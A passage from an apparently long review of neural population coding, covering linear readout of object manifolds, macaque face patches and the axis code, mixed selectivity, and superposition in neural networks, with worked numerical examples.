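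Higher-dimensional manifolds can help a learner who has few examples, although they reduce the number of objects that a hyperplane can separate. Li and colleagues also consider a learner who sees only a few examples of two new animals, say coatis and numbats. The learner averages the examples of each into a prototype and assigns every new picture to the nearer prototype. An average of a few examples will miss the true centre of the manifold. If the manifold extends in many directions, the error is spread over all of them, and little of it falls along the line between the two animals' centres, where it would cause mistakes.

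Recordings from macaques fit the idea that the brain may need some of each. Li and colleagues found that learning from a few examples worked better with activity from IT than from V4. Manifolds in IT also had somewhat more dimensions than those in V4, though both had few. Which area has the better format therefore depends partly on whether the downstream stage has to separate many familiar objects or learn a new one quickly.

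### Distances between patterns

Researchers can also study format without a readout, by measuring how far apart the population states are. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they record the activity pattern for each of K pictures, calculate the distance between every two patterns, and arrange the results in a K-by-K table. They can then compare tables from two brain areas, or from a brain and a computer model, without matching individual neurons. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models of vision with fMRI data from human IT and cell recordings from monkey IT. Models that categorised pictures better also had tables more like those of IT.

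Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, explain why the distances matter for linear readout. The table fixes the arrangement of the points, except that the whole arrangement may be shifted, rotated or reflected. A linear reader can compensate for these changes by adjusting its weights and threshold. Two populations with the same table therefore support the same linear readouts if the noise is equally large in every direction and for every picture. If such noise also follows a bell curve, the distance between two average patterns determines how often the best possible reader confuses them. Real noise is rarely so regular, but researchers can correct for some of the irregularity by rescaling the responses.

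In the example, adding the third unit moves the bright empty scene away from everything else. Its distance from each face grows from 1 to √2, and its distance from the dim empty scene grows from √2 to √3. Those changes alone make faces linearly readable. Each face is still closer to the dim empty scene, at a distance of 1, than to the other face, at √2. A researcher who looked for a cluster of faces in the table would therefore not find one, even though a weighted sum picks out the faces perfectly.

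RSA also doesn't measure how a difference is spread across neurons. A large difference in a few neurons and a small difference in many can produce the same distance. The spread matters when a downstream stage receives output from only some of the neurons, but not when it receives output from all of them.

### Readouts from monkey and rat cortex

In 2005, Hung and colleagues applied linear classifiers to neural activity in macaque IT. According to DiCarlo and Cox, the classifiers could accurately identify an object's category from firing rates within 300 milliseconds of the picture's appearance. Even the first spikes to reach IT, after about 125 milliseconds, were enough for robust recognition. Signals would not have had time to travel up to IT, back to V1 and up again before a linear classifier could read the category, but there was time for feedback within an area or between neighbouring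 areas.

A stronger test is whether the same kind of readout predicts behaviour. Majaj and colleagues reported in 2015 that weighted sums of IT firing rates predict how well people recognise objects. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) combines an existing model of the link between IT activity and recognition with a model of how single IT neurons change with visual experience. The combined model predicted how people's recognition changes after they see objects without being told what the objects are. A prediction about learning is harder to get right by accident than a match to fixed performance, but it still does not identify the neurons that read IT or the weights they use.

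The most detailed comparison of information with format comes from rats. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) recorded from V1 and three areas beside it (LM, LI and LL) in 26 anaesthetised rats. They showed the rats 380 views of ten objects, varying position, size, angle and brightness, and trained linear classifiers to tell two objects apart across views.

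V1 neurons are very sensitive to brightness, so if one object is brighter than another in most views, V1 activity can appear to identify the object when it only reflects the difference in brightness. The main comparison therefore used pairs of objects with nearly equal brightness, and only three pairs qualified for the population analysis.

| Area | Units recorded | Surface area relative to V1 | Accuracy with 96 units (chance is 50%) |
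|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 228 | 100% | about 66% |
| LM | 131 | 31% | about 59% |
| LI | 260 | 3.5% | about 68% |
| LL | 152 | 2.1% | about 76% |

Accuracy was highest in LL, the last of the four areas, but it did not rise steadily, because LM did worse than V1. When the researchers matched brightness less strictly and tested 23 pairs, LL was still best, but V1 did as well as LI.

Total information went the other way. The median neuron carried about 0.12 bits about which picture was showing in V1 and only about 0.06 in LL, and nearly all of the loss was information about brightness. Information about the object's identity across views did increase per neuron. That doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because LL is so much smaller than V1 that the area as a whole need not carry more. (It also receives some signals that bypass V1.)

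Two results from Tafazoli and colleagues point to a change in the format of the information in LL, beyond the greater amount each neuron carried. They compared 48 units from LL with 96 from V1, LM or LI, which roughly made up for the difference in relevant information per neuron, and LL still performed better in all comparisons but one. Within single neurons, a linear readout could extract about 55% of the view-independent information about identity in V1 and about 70% in LL.

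To address the worry about arbitrary labellings, the researchers also ran a control in which they mixed half the views of one object with half the views of the other and trained classifiers to separate the two mixtures. Accuracy was barely above chance in every area, which means that LL made groupings by object easier to read than arbitrary groupings of the same pictures.

A harder test was to train the classifier on a single view of each object and test it on the others. Accuracy fell to just under 60% in LL and was barely above chance in the other areas. A hyperplane that works for many views may exist but be hard to find from only one. Even the 76% accuracy is far from showing separable manifolds, since a readout of a completely tangled pair of units can reach 75%. The rat results are good evidence that information about objects becomes more explicit across the areas, but not that it becomes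 fully explicit. The rats were unconscious, so there was no behaviour to compare with the readout.

### Whether linear means usable

All these studies count information as explicit if a linear readout can decode it. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen define an explicit representation more generally, as one whose content biological neurons can decode in a single step. The two definitions agree only if a neuron's single step is a weighted sum with a threshold.

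Real neurons can do more than take a weighted sum, because their dendrites, the branches that receive most of their inputs, can combine nearby signals nonlinearly before the cell body adds up the results. If one branch computed a AND b, a single neuron could find the face in the original two-unit area without a third unit there. Linear readouts can also miss differences in variability. Suppose two pictures evoke the same average pattern, but responses to one are more scattered. A weighted sum cannot exploit this difference, but a reader that responded to distance from the average could. A linear decoder's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is unusable.

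A linear decoder's success also doesn't show that the information is usable. The decoder receives input from every recorded neuron, while a cortical neuron receives input from only a small part of an area. If information about a face is spread thinly over a million neurons, a weighted sum of all of them might recover it even if no weighted sum of a few thousand could. Even in the small example, a reader with no connection to c has only the two tangled units. Tafazoli and colleagues mention this limit when they explain why it may help to concentrate more information about objects in each neuron, even if the area as a whole gains none.

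The right standard may also depend on where the signals go. *Neural Representations Observed* notes that discussions of explicit coding have concerned sensory areas. It is unclear whether the same test suits motor cortex, which tends to send its output to muscles and to circuits that generate patterns of movement.

These difficulties depend on a choice about where the representation ends and the reader begins. A reader that is allowed two steps, first computing c and then summing, can get the information from the original early area. DiCarlo and Cox concede that, computationally, the difference between a complicated readout from the retina and a simple readout after several transformations is largely a matter of terminology. They prefer the simple readout because it fits the anatomy and because a single neuron could plausibly do it.

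Those are good reasons for comparing areas with a linear readout, since giving every area the same limited reader reveals differences in format. But "explicit" is a relative term, short for "readable by this kind of reader, with these connections, in this many steps". Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen add that people who call a population an explicit representation tacitly assume that later neurons use the information. To test that assumption, experimenters have to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes.

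## How faces are coded along the primate visual system

Researchers have followed changes of format most closely for faces. Taubert, Wardle and Ungerleider recall that Charles Gross was among the first to identify neurons in macaque IT that respond selectively to faces, in the 1970s. Neuroscientists call a neuron a face cell if it responds more to faces than to other objects. Like many other IT neurons, face cells often tolerate changes in position, size and lighting, and according to *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain*, some also tolerate changes in the angle of view.

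In 1997 Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun used fMRI to scan 15 people while they looked at pictures of faces and common objects. In 12 of them, one brain region responded significantly more to faces, which the researchers named the fusiform face area (FFA). But fMRI cannot resolve single neurons, so the FFA could consist entirely of face cells or contain only a modest majority of them.

fMRI reveals six face-selective regions, known as face patches, in the macaque temporal lobes. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006), in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, used scans to guide electrodes into one of these patches and found that almost every cell there preferred faces. Humans also have several face-selective areas, but Yovel and Freiwald (2013), in *Face recognition systems in monkey and human*, point out that the two species have evolved separately for 25 million years.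 A finding about one macaque patch is therefore only indirect evidence about the FFA.

### From head view to identity

The brain has six face patches, which is puzzling if nearly all the cells in each one prefer faces. Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, recorded from four of them to find out how they differ. From back to front, these were the middle lateral and middle fundus patches (ML and MF), the anterior lateral patch (AL) and the anterior medial patch (AM). Cells in ML and MF behaved so similarly that Freiwald and Tsao analysed them together.

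They began with 128 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit, gadgets and other things. In ML/MF, 97% of the cells that responded to the pictures were face-selective, including a few that faces suppressed. The share was lower further forward, at 86% in AL and 89% in AM, even though both patches appear to get their main input from ML/MF.

A second set of pictures explained the drop. It showed 25 people from eight angles each: both full profiles, both half profiles, straight ahead, looking up, looking down, and from behind. All the faces in the first set had been frontal, but many AL cells responded only to profiles. Some AM cells responded to only a couple of the 25 people, which would explain why the few faces in the first set did not activate them.

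| Patch | Cells compared | Effect of head view | Cells tuned to identity | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML/MF | 121 | Strong; cells prefer particular views | 19% | 88 ms |
| AL | 189 | Strong, but mirror-image views evoke similar responses | 45% | 104 ms |
| AM | 158 | Weak, except for the back of the head | 73% | 124 ms |

In ML/MF, the population states formed one cluster per head angle, with neighbouring angles in neighbouring clusters. A cell that preferred profiles responded to either the left or the right profile, but not both.

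In AL the left and right profiles shared a cluster. Of 215 AL cells, 92 responded at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to frontal faces, and their response to the opposite profile was on average 92% as strong as to the first. To map this more finely, Freiwald and Tsao recorded from 57 AL cells while showing monkeys a computer-generated head at random angles. In 43 of the cells, the response peaked at two separate, mirror-image angles. AL thus loses much of the difference between left and right profiles but keeps the difference between profile and frontal views.

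AM was the most tolerant of changes in viewpoint. Its population response to one person in left profile was more similar to its response to the same person looking up than to its response to someone else in left profile. The monkeys had never met any of these people, so this tolerance cannot have come from learning each face separately. Some AM cells responded to nearly every face, while others responded selectively to two people from almost any angle. The less selective cells, as well as the more selective ones, carried view-independent information about identity.

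In terms of object manifolds, the population states for different views of one person are separated by head angle in ML/MF and close together in AM. Freiwald and Tsao measured this by correlating population states, which gives evidence about the distances between states but does not directly test whether a linear readout can separate people.

The latencies suggest that signals pass from ML/MF to AL and then to AM, whose responses also show traces of AL's mirror symmetry. In AL and AM, information about identity across views kept increasing after the overall response had peaked, which suggests that signals also circulate within or between patches. Face processing extends to the frontal lobe as well. *Fast face-selective responses in prefrontal face patches of the macaque* (2025) describes recordings from 2,459 neurons in anterior temporal and frontal patches. The frontal patches contained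 a smaller share of face-selective neurons than the temporal patches, mixed with neurons that responded to other things.

### The axis code

An AM cell that responds to two people out of 25, from any angle, looks like a detector for those two people. Chang and Tsao (2017) tested whether this is so in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*. To do so, they needed a way to describe any face in numbers.

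The researchers took 200 frontal photographs and marked 58 landmarks on each, such as points along the outlines of the face and its features. The positions of the landmarks describe the face's shape. They then warped every photograph to move its landmarks to their average positions, which left only differences in appearance, such as skin tone, eye colour and surface texture. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced each face's shape to 25 numbers and its appearance to another 25. Each face was then a point **f** in a 50-dimensional space, with the average face at the origin. Most of the dimensions change several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for example, alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

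The process also runs in reverse, so any point in the space yields a realistic picture. Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 faces this way and showed them to two monkeys while recording from 205 cells, 106 in ML/MF and 99 in AM. An earlier study of cartoon faces by Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, had found that the firing of middle-patch cells rises steadily with features such as the distance between the eyes. The new recordings showed the same ramps for realistic faces. To a good approximation, a cell's firing rate was

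r = **c** · **f** + c₀

Here c₀ is a constant and **c** lists how much each of the 50 numbers raises or lowers the cell's firing. The vector **c** is also a direction in face space, called the cell's preferred axis, and the dot product measures how far along that axis a face lies. The axes of ML/MF cells lay mostly in the shape dimensions, and those of AM cells mostly in the appearance dimensions. This fits AM's tolerance to viewpoint, because small turns of the head mainly change shape.

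In an invented two-dimensional example, a cell has **c** = (4, 3) and c₀ = 20. It fires at 20 spikes per second to the average face, (0, 0). It also fires at 20 to the face (−3, 4), because −12 + 12 + 20 = 20, and to the face (3, −4). These two faces lie on opposite sides of the average and may look nothing alike, but the cell's firing rate doesn't distinguish them. A second cell with **c** = (3, −4) and c₀ = 30 does, firing at 5 to the first and 55 to the second. In the full 50-dimensional space, each cell's firing rate is unaffected by changes in the 49 dimensions perpendicular to its axis, so it takes at least 50 cells with linearly independent axes to determine every coordinate.

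For the whole population the equation becomes **r** = S**f** + **c₀**, with one cell's axis in each row of the table S. If it holds, a linear readout should recover **f** from **r**. Chang and Tsao fitted such a readout to the responses to 1,999 faces, used it to estimate the 50 coordinates of the remaining face, and turned the estimate back into a picture. The reconstructions closely resembled what the monkeys had seen. When the task was to pick the right face out of 40 by finding the nearest coordinates, the estimates were correct about 75% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing. (The researchers recorded the cells one after another and combined the results, whereas a downstream stage in the brain would receive signals, and noise, from many cells at once.)

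A decoder could also reconstruct faces well from cells that each respond most strongly to one particular face, so good reconstructions do not show how single cells code faces. Under this alternative, the exemplar model, a cell fires less the further a face lies from that particular face, in any direction. The axis model instead predicts that firing stays the same along directions perpendicular to the cell's axis.

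Chang and Tsao tested this most directly by generating faces for each cell. For each of 22 cells, they worked out the axis during the recording, generated 144 faces that varied along it and along a perpendicular direction, and measured the cell's responses to them. Firing varied strongly along the axis and only 8.5% as much along the perpendicular direction. In another comparison, the axis model explained 57% of the variance in 32 cells' responses to new faces, while the exemplar model explained 42%. Noise in the responses limited any model to about 71%.

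Even the highly selective AM cells followed the pattern. Their firing stays low along most of the axis and climbs steeply near one end. Few faces in an ordinary set lie that far out, so the cell seems selective for individuals, but the faces that excite it can differ in every respect other than their position along the axis. The population therefore carries information about who is present, which a linear readout can extract, but no cell that Chang and Tsao tested in this way behaved as a detector for a person.

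In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that it cracked the code for recognising individuals. Neuroscientists had long known that face cells fire differently to different faces and had proposed that populations encode identity, so Rossion and Taubert consider the idea of one neuron per person a straw man. They have a point about the history, but the exemplar model that Chang and Tsao tested is less extreme than one neuron per person. A population of broadly tuned exemplar cells is also a population code, and the results with perpendicular faces are evidence against that model.

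A more direct challenge is evidence that some cells have V-shaped tuning, responding least to the average face and more strongly as a face departs from it in either direction. A linear response along an axis cannot produce this pattern. Chang and Tsao did not find V-shaped tuning, but a conference abstract, *Comparing visual responses in frontal versus temporal cortex macaque face patch neurons*, reports it in both frontal and temporal patches, for morphs that ran from caricatures of a face through near-average faces to that face's opposite. The axis code may describe responses to one kind of stimulus well and responses to others less well.

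### Responses to things that are not faces

All 2,000 of those pictures were faces, so the axes could belong to a space of faces or to a larger space of objects. This doubt dates to 2001, when Haxby and colleagues reported distinct fMRI patterns for faces, bottles and other categories. They could identify a category even after excluding the regions that responded most to it. They could also tell all the categories apart using only a region that responded most to one of them. Haxby told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society in an interview that the work's second major contribution was the discovery that visual cortex has no patches that process only one category.

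That conclusion goes beyond the data, because decoding shoes from a face-selective region shows only that its activity carries information about shoes. In 2002 Spiridon and Kanwisher reported fMRI results that seemed to contradict Haxby's. Cowell and Cottrell then trained a single computer model of object recognition and applied pattern analysis to its object-encoding layer. The model reproduced both sets of findings, so neither result is strong evidence of how the underlying system is organised.

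Recordings from single cells provide stronger evidence. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) measured how cells in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects. The responses were graded, and a cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape properties could not account for this relationship. Responses to objects also provided information about a cell's tuning that responses to faces alone did not.

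One explanation is that face cells use the same kind of axis as every other cell in IT, in a space that contains all objects. A deep network trained to classify photographs can supply the coordinates **f** for a teapot as well as a face, and r = **c** · **f** + c₀ then applies to both. A face cell would simply be a cell whose axis points towards the part of the space where faces lie. A teapot slightly further along that axis than a chair should excite the cell slightly more, even though neither looks much like a face.

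To find the features that face cells prefer, Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm that generates images and repeatedly alters them to make a cell fire more. The images need not show realistic objects. Those evolved for face cells made the cells fire strongly, but people did not see the images as real faces. The researchers conclude that the cells respond to visual features that usually occur with faces.

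Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*, compared responses in face-selective tissue with 560,000 small fragments of natural photographs. For each recording site, they chose the fragment whose similarity to 104 test pictures correlated best with the site's responses. The average correlation was 0.68, and the chosen fragments accounted for both the general preference for faces and the differences in response among faces. With so many candidates, some fragment was bound to fit fairly well, so the correlation of 0.53 for 500 pictures not used in the choice is better evidence. Several of the best fragments contained parts of faces, which makes it hard to separate general visual features from facial ones.

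### A code that changes within one response

Defenders of specialisation claim that once the brain has detected a face, it processes the face by a special mechanism. This can be true even if face cells respond to other objects too, and it would explain why people discriminate eyes and noses best when they appear in a whole, upright face. Electrical stimulation of face patches also distorts how faces look without changing how other objects look.

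Shi, Bi, Tsao and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, looked for such a mechanism with the axis model. If a face cell uses one general axis, fitting the model to its responses to objects should give the same axis as fitting it to its responses to faces. They showed macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects, and took each picture's coordinates from a late layer of AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. In the main data set, from ML, both fits worked for 151 cells. The object axes consistently pointed towards the region of the space that contains faces, while the face axes pointed in all directions. Neither kind of axis could predict responses to the other kind of picture.

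This mismatch alone is ambiguous, because a cell with fixed but curved tuning, such as a peak somewhere among the faces, would also yield different straight-line fits in different parts of the space. The timing is harder to explain this way. When Shi and colleagues refitted the axes in 20-millisecond windows, the face and object axes agreed between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared. Shortly after 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed direction while the object axis did not. In 62% of the ML cells, the face axis clearly reversed along the two main dimensions of the object space, and tuning to finer differences between faces emerged. The same change happened slightly later in AM, so feedback from AM is unlikely to have caused it in ML.

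Strong firing did not trigger the switch. Pictures of headless animal bodies excited the cells more than some faces did but left the axes unchanged, while some degraded faces changed the axes despite evoking weak responses.

Shi and colleagues interpret the early phase as detecting a face and the later one as telling faces apart. When they reconstructed faces from many cells, the later phase gave more recognisable results. With few cells the early phase did better, because its tuning concentrates on the few dimensions in which faces differ most. A linear readout fitted to one phase failed completely on the other. This complicates the idea of explicit information, since a downstream neuron with a single fixed set of weights could not read both phases equally well. Chang and Tsao's earlier work counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so their axes average over both phases.

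Much of what Vinken and colleagues found still holds. If a cell's responses to objects predict its preference for faces, its object axis should point towards faces, as they found. But that axis does not predict how the cell distinguishes one face from another late in its response, and Vinken and colleagues did not analyse how tuning changes over time. Face cells can therefore share a general code with the rest of IT when they respond to objects, or early in their response to a face, and still code faces differently later.

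But the specialisation may be a matter of degree. Shi and colleagues also saw changes of axis in many neurons outside the face patches, in response to the stimuli those neurons preferred, though these changes were weaker and less consistent. Only about half of the cells they recorded in ML and AM met their criterion for preferring faces, far below the 97% in the earlier ML/MF recordings, although the two studies used different criteria and different electrodes. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) reports that the axes for familiar faces also change late in the response. Grace Lindsay, a psychologist at New York University who took no part in the 2026 study, told The Transmitter that neuroscientists should give up strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has one fixed response to each stimulus.

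### Neurons that respond to a known person

Researchers using electrodes in human patients have found cells that come closer to standing for an individual. The cells, called identity neurons, are beyond visual cortex, in the amygdala and hippocampus, which are important for emotion and memory. They respond to many different images of one person, and researchers think they help to build memories of events (Cao and colleagues, 2025). The best-known example responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Cells of this type can also respond to a person's written name or voice, so facial features alone cannot explain their responses.

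But some of these neurons respond to several people whose faces share visual features, as measured by a network trained to recognise faces. So a cell that seems to encode identity may encode a region of face space, and an experimenter who shows only a few celebrities could easily confuse the two.

### Four candidates for the content

When a monkey looks at a photograph of a stranger, the activity in its face patches could be about several things.

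The population's activity could represent the presence of a face. The early response fits this reading, as does the lack of a later response to headless bodies. But the population also distinguishes between faces, and its graded responses to objects look more like a measure of how much each object resembles a face than a yes-or-no signal.

Identity is another candidate, and the best evidence for it is that AM groups views by person. But the monkeys knew these people only from photographs, and a population that groups views of a head by its visible features would also group the views of two identical twins together. The human cells that respond to a name as well as a face more plausibly represent a particular person.

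Chang and Tsao's results favour a point in a space of shapes and appearances. Their choice of space matters: when they replaced it with coordinates computed directly from the pixels, the axis model explained only about 31% of the variance, down from 57%. But the data cannot single out their 50 dimensions as the features that the cells encode. Suppose someone mixes the dimensions into 50 new ones, **g** = A**f**, where A is any table of weights that can be inverted. Then

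r = **c** · **f** + c₀ = (**c**A⁻¹) · **g** + c₀

and the cell has an axis in the new space that predicts its firing exactly as well. At most, the recordings pick out a space of possible faces, and they leave open which directions in it deserve names.

Finally, the activity could represent visual features that are common in faces but also occur in other objects. This would explain why face cells respond to clocks and fruit, and why the images that drive them hardest are odd. It fits the late response less well, because the new tuning appears for faces but not for other objects that excite the same cells. To account for that, the features would have to meet a further condition, such as occurring together in the arrangement of a face, and then there is little difference between representing those features and representing a face.

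These interpretations are compatible, because the activity of the same cells can vary with the presence of a face, its shape, its appearance and the direction it is turned, and different readouts could extract each of these.

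## One population that carries several features at once

A neuron that decodes identity from a face patch receives activity that also varies with pose and lighting. Researchers often call such information entangled, but they use the word to mean four different things.

Object manifolds in a population's activity are tangled when no hyperplane can separate them. Li and colleagues use "entangled" more loosely, for manifolds so large and high-dimensional that each neuron adds little to the number of separable objects. A single neuron has mixed selectivity when its firing depends on a combination of features, such as who is present and which way the head is turned. Features may also lie along non-orthogonal directions, so that the shift in the population state when identity changes is not at right angles to the shift when pose changes. In superposition, a population codes more features than it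 has units, so some feature directions must overlap.

### Two features in two units

Let f be a number that describes a face's identity, such as its position on one dimension of face space, and let p describe its pose. Two units respond as

**r** = f(1, 0) + p(0.6, 0.8)

The first unit's activity is therefore f + 0.6p, and the second unit's is 0.8p. The angle between the two directions is about 53 degrees.

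The obvious way to read identity is to project **r** on the identity direction, (1, 0). This gives f + 0.6p, so a turn of the head looks like a change of person. The readout (1, −0.75) avoids the mistake by using the second unit to subtract the effect of pose:

1 × (f + 0.6p) − 0.75 × 0.8p = f

But the exact readout also picks up noise from both units. If each unit has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the readout's noise has standard deviation σ√(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25σ, compared with σ for the projection. When pose varies little, the projection is more accurate. The exact readout has the smaller average error only if the standard deviation of p (around a mean of zero) is above 1.25σ.

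The extra noise depends on the angle between the identity and pose directions. If pose lay along (0.96, 0.28), only 16 degrees from identity, the exact readout would multiply the noise by about 3.6. If the directions were orthogonal, it would add no extra noise, even if both units had mixed selectivity. For example, when the units respond as 0.6f − 0.8p and 0.8f + 0.6p, the readout (0.6, 0.8) recovers f and leaves the noise at σ.

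Now suppose that lighting, l, moves the original state along (0, 1). The units respond as f + 0.6p and 0.8p + l, and the readout (1, −0.75) gives f − 0.75l. No choice of weights can cancel both pose and lighting while preserving f, because only one line in the plane is at right angles to the pose direction, and weights along that line differ only in scale. With two units, a readout that cancels pose also cancels a third feature only if that feature lies along the same line as pose.

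| Activity of the two units | Mixed selectivity | Directions of the features | Linear readout of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, p | None | Orthogonal | Exact, with no extra noise |
| 0.6f − 0.8p, 0.8f + 0.6p | Both units | Orthogonal | Exact, with no extra noise |
| f + 0.6p, 0.8p | First unit | Overlapping | Exact, with 1.25 times the noise |
| f + 0.6p, 0.8p + l | Both units | Overlapping, with more features than units | Contaminated by pose or lighting |
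| f XOR p, p (each 0 or 1) | First unit | The identity direction reverses when pose changes | Impossible |

The last row is the tangled code from the earlier face-and-lighting example, with pose in place of lighting.

### Reading a feature and writing it

The direction for changing identity alone differs from the direction for reading it. An experimenter who can set the activity of these units can change identity without changing pose by adding a multiple of (1, 0), but not by adding a multiple of the readout, (1, −0.75). For example, adding 0.64 times the readout, or (0.64, −0.48), raises f by exactly 1 but also lowers the second unit's activity by 0.48. Since that activity is 0.8p, p falls by 0.6.

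The same holds for larger populations. If the features are listed in **z** and their directions are the columns of a table D, then **r** = D**z**. Exact readouts form the rows of a table W with WD = I, where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of W is therefore at right angles to the directions of all the other features. A row can point along its own feature's direction only if that direction is also at right angles to the others.

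A language model, for example, scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with that word's output vector. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains how Park, Choe and Veitch use this to define two directions for a concept such as "man to woman". Subtracting the output vector for "man" from the one for "woman" gives a direction for reading the concept. Subtracting the hidden state after "He is the monarch of England" from the one after "She is the monarch of England" gives a direction for writing it.

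Park and colleagues also propose using the covariance of the output vectors to measure angles, so that concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal. Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions of their proofs but notes that the method seems to separate concepts well in practice. A change of coordinates can also make the two directions in the small example orthogonal, but this does not make the features easier to read out, because the noise changes too.

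### More features than units

The overlap in superposition can be worthwhile if most features are absent most of the time. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed this with very small networks, which Bau describes. Each network had to squeeze a list of invented features, **x**, through a smaller number of hidden units and then recover it:

**h** = W**x**

**x̂** = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**)

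Here **x̂** is the network's estimate of the features, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When features were often active, or when the researchers left out the ReLU, the trained networks kept the most important features and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, networks with the ReLU stored more features than they had hidden units.

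A single hidden unit can carry two features, x₁ and x₂, if they are never negative and rarely active together. Suppose the unit computes h = x₁ − x₂, and the network estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the estimates are correct. Without the ReLU, the estimate of x₂ would be −1. If both features are 1, then h = 0 and both estimates are wrongly 0. If the features are independent and each is active in one input in a hundred, this happens in one input in 10,000. If each is active half the time, it happens in one input in four. Researchers use learned dictionaries of directions to try to undo this kind of packing in large networks.

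In 1990 Paul Smolensky used "superposition" in an older sense, for codes in which the pattern for "A and B" is the sum of the patterns for A and B. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this in a vision network. The sum of the activation patterns for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball roughly matched the pattern for a picture of both. The same was true for photographs of a dog and a cat. In ten further examples, sums of activation patterns matched better than a baseline, while sums of pixels did not.

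Such a code need not have more features than units, and it cannot combine them by simple addition alone. If the pattern for a pink elephant were just "pink" plus "elephant", a pink elephant beside a grey ball would evoke the same pattern as a grey elephant beside a pink ball. Bau traces a version of this problem to a 1987 book on distributed codes. If one group of neurons codes horizontal position and another codes vertical position, showing two points at once leaves it unclear which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. A unit that responds only to pink elephants would remove the ambiguity, so separating features completely loses information about which ones belong together.

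### What "disentangled" means

In a disentangled code, a change in one feature alters only one part of the code. Researchers disagree about what counts as a part.

Researchers who train networks to generate images usually call a code disentangled when each unit carries a single feature. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021), for example, fits a regression that predicts each feature from the units, and counts a code as more disentangled if each unit matters for fewer features. By this standard, the code (0.6f − 0.8p, 0.8f + 0.6p) is entangled, because each unit depends on both f and p.

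But that code is only a rotation of (f, p). Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, treat rotation as harmless because a linear reader can compensate for it. In their sense, a population can be disentangled even if every neuron has mixed selectivity. Klindt and colleagues start from theoretical results according to which networks trained to classify can recover features up to a linear transformation, which may stretch and skew the code as well as rotate it. They reserve "disentangled" for the features that a further step extracts.

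### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

Mixed selectivity is linear if a neuron adds the effects of different features, as the first unit does when it computes f + 0.6p. It is nonlinear if the effect of one feature depends on another, as in a neuron that fires for one person's face only when the face is in profile. The extra unit that computed a AND b in the earlier example was nonlinear, and adding it made an unreadable feature readable.

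Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, argue that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, benefits in the same way. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to seemingly disordered mixtures of the task's features, yet the researchers could read each feature from the population even after removing single cells' selectivity for it. The diverse nonlinear mixtures spread the population's states over many dimensions, so linear readouts can group the same states in many different ways. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made errors. This connects the geometry with behaviour, though whatever caused the errors, such as a lapse of attention, could also have caused the fall.

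It is less certain how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports a difference between the two areas, but only a limited amount of nonlinear mixing in either.

### Readouts that work in new conditions

High dimensionality can keep a readout from generalizing. If every combination of features evoked its own random pattern, a linear readout could learn any grouping, but what it learned from some combinations wouldn't help with the rest. Bernardi and colleagues therefore train a linear readout on some experimental conditions and test it on others. They call its accuracy on the new conditions cross-condition generalization performance, and they say a feature is in an abstract format if this accuracy is higher than random patterns would allow.

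The code (f + 0.6p, 0.8p) shows how this differs from ordinary decoding. Let identity f and pose p each be 0 or 1. At pose 0, the two identities evoke the states (0, 0) and (1, 0), and a readout trained on these alone will put its boundary halfway between them, where the first unit's activity is 0.5. At pose 1, the states are (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8), which are both on the same side of that boundary, so accuracy at this pose is 50%. A readout trained at both poses could find the weights (1, −0.75) and make no mistakes. If the identity and pose directions were orthogonal, training at one pose would be enough.

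Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to 1,378 neurons from two monkeys, in the hippocampus, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex (which they also count as prefrontal). On each trial a monkey saw one of four abstract images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response and the reward for every image changed simultaneously, without any signal. The monkeys could recover quickly by inference, since after seeing one or more images under the new rules, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the change.

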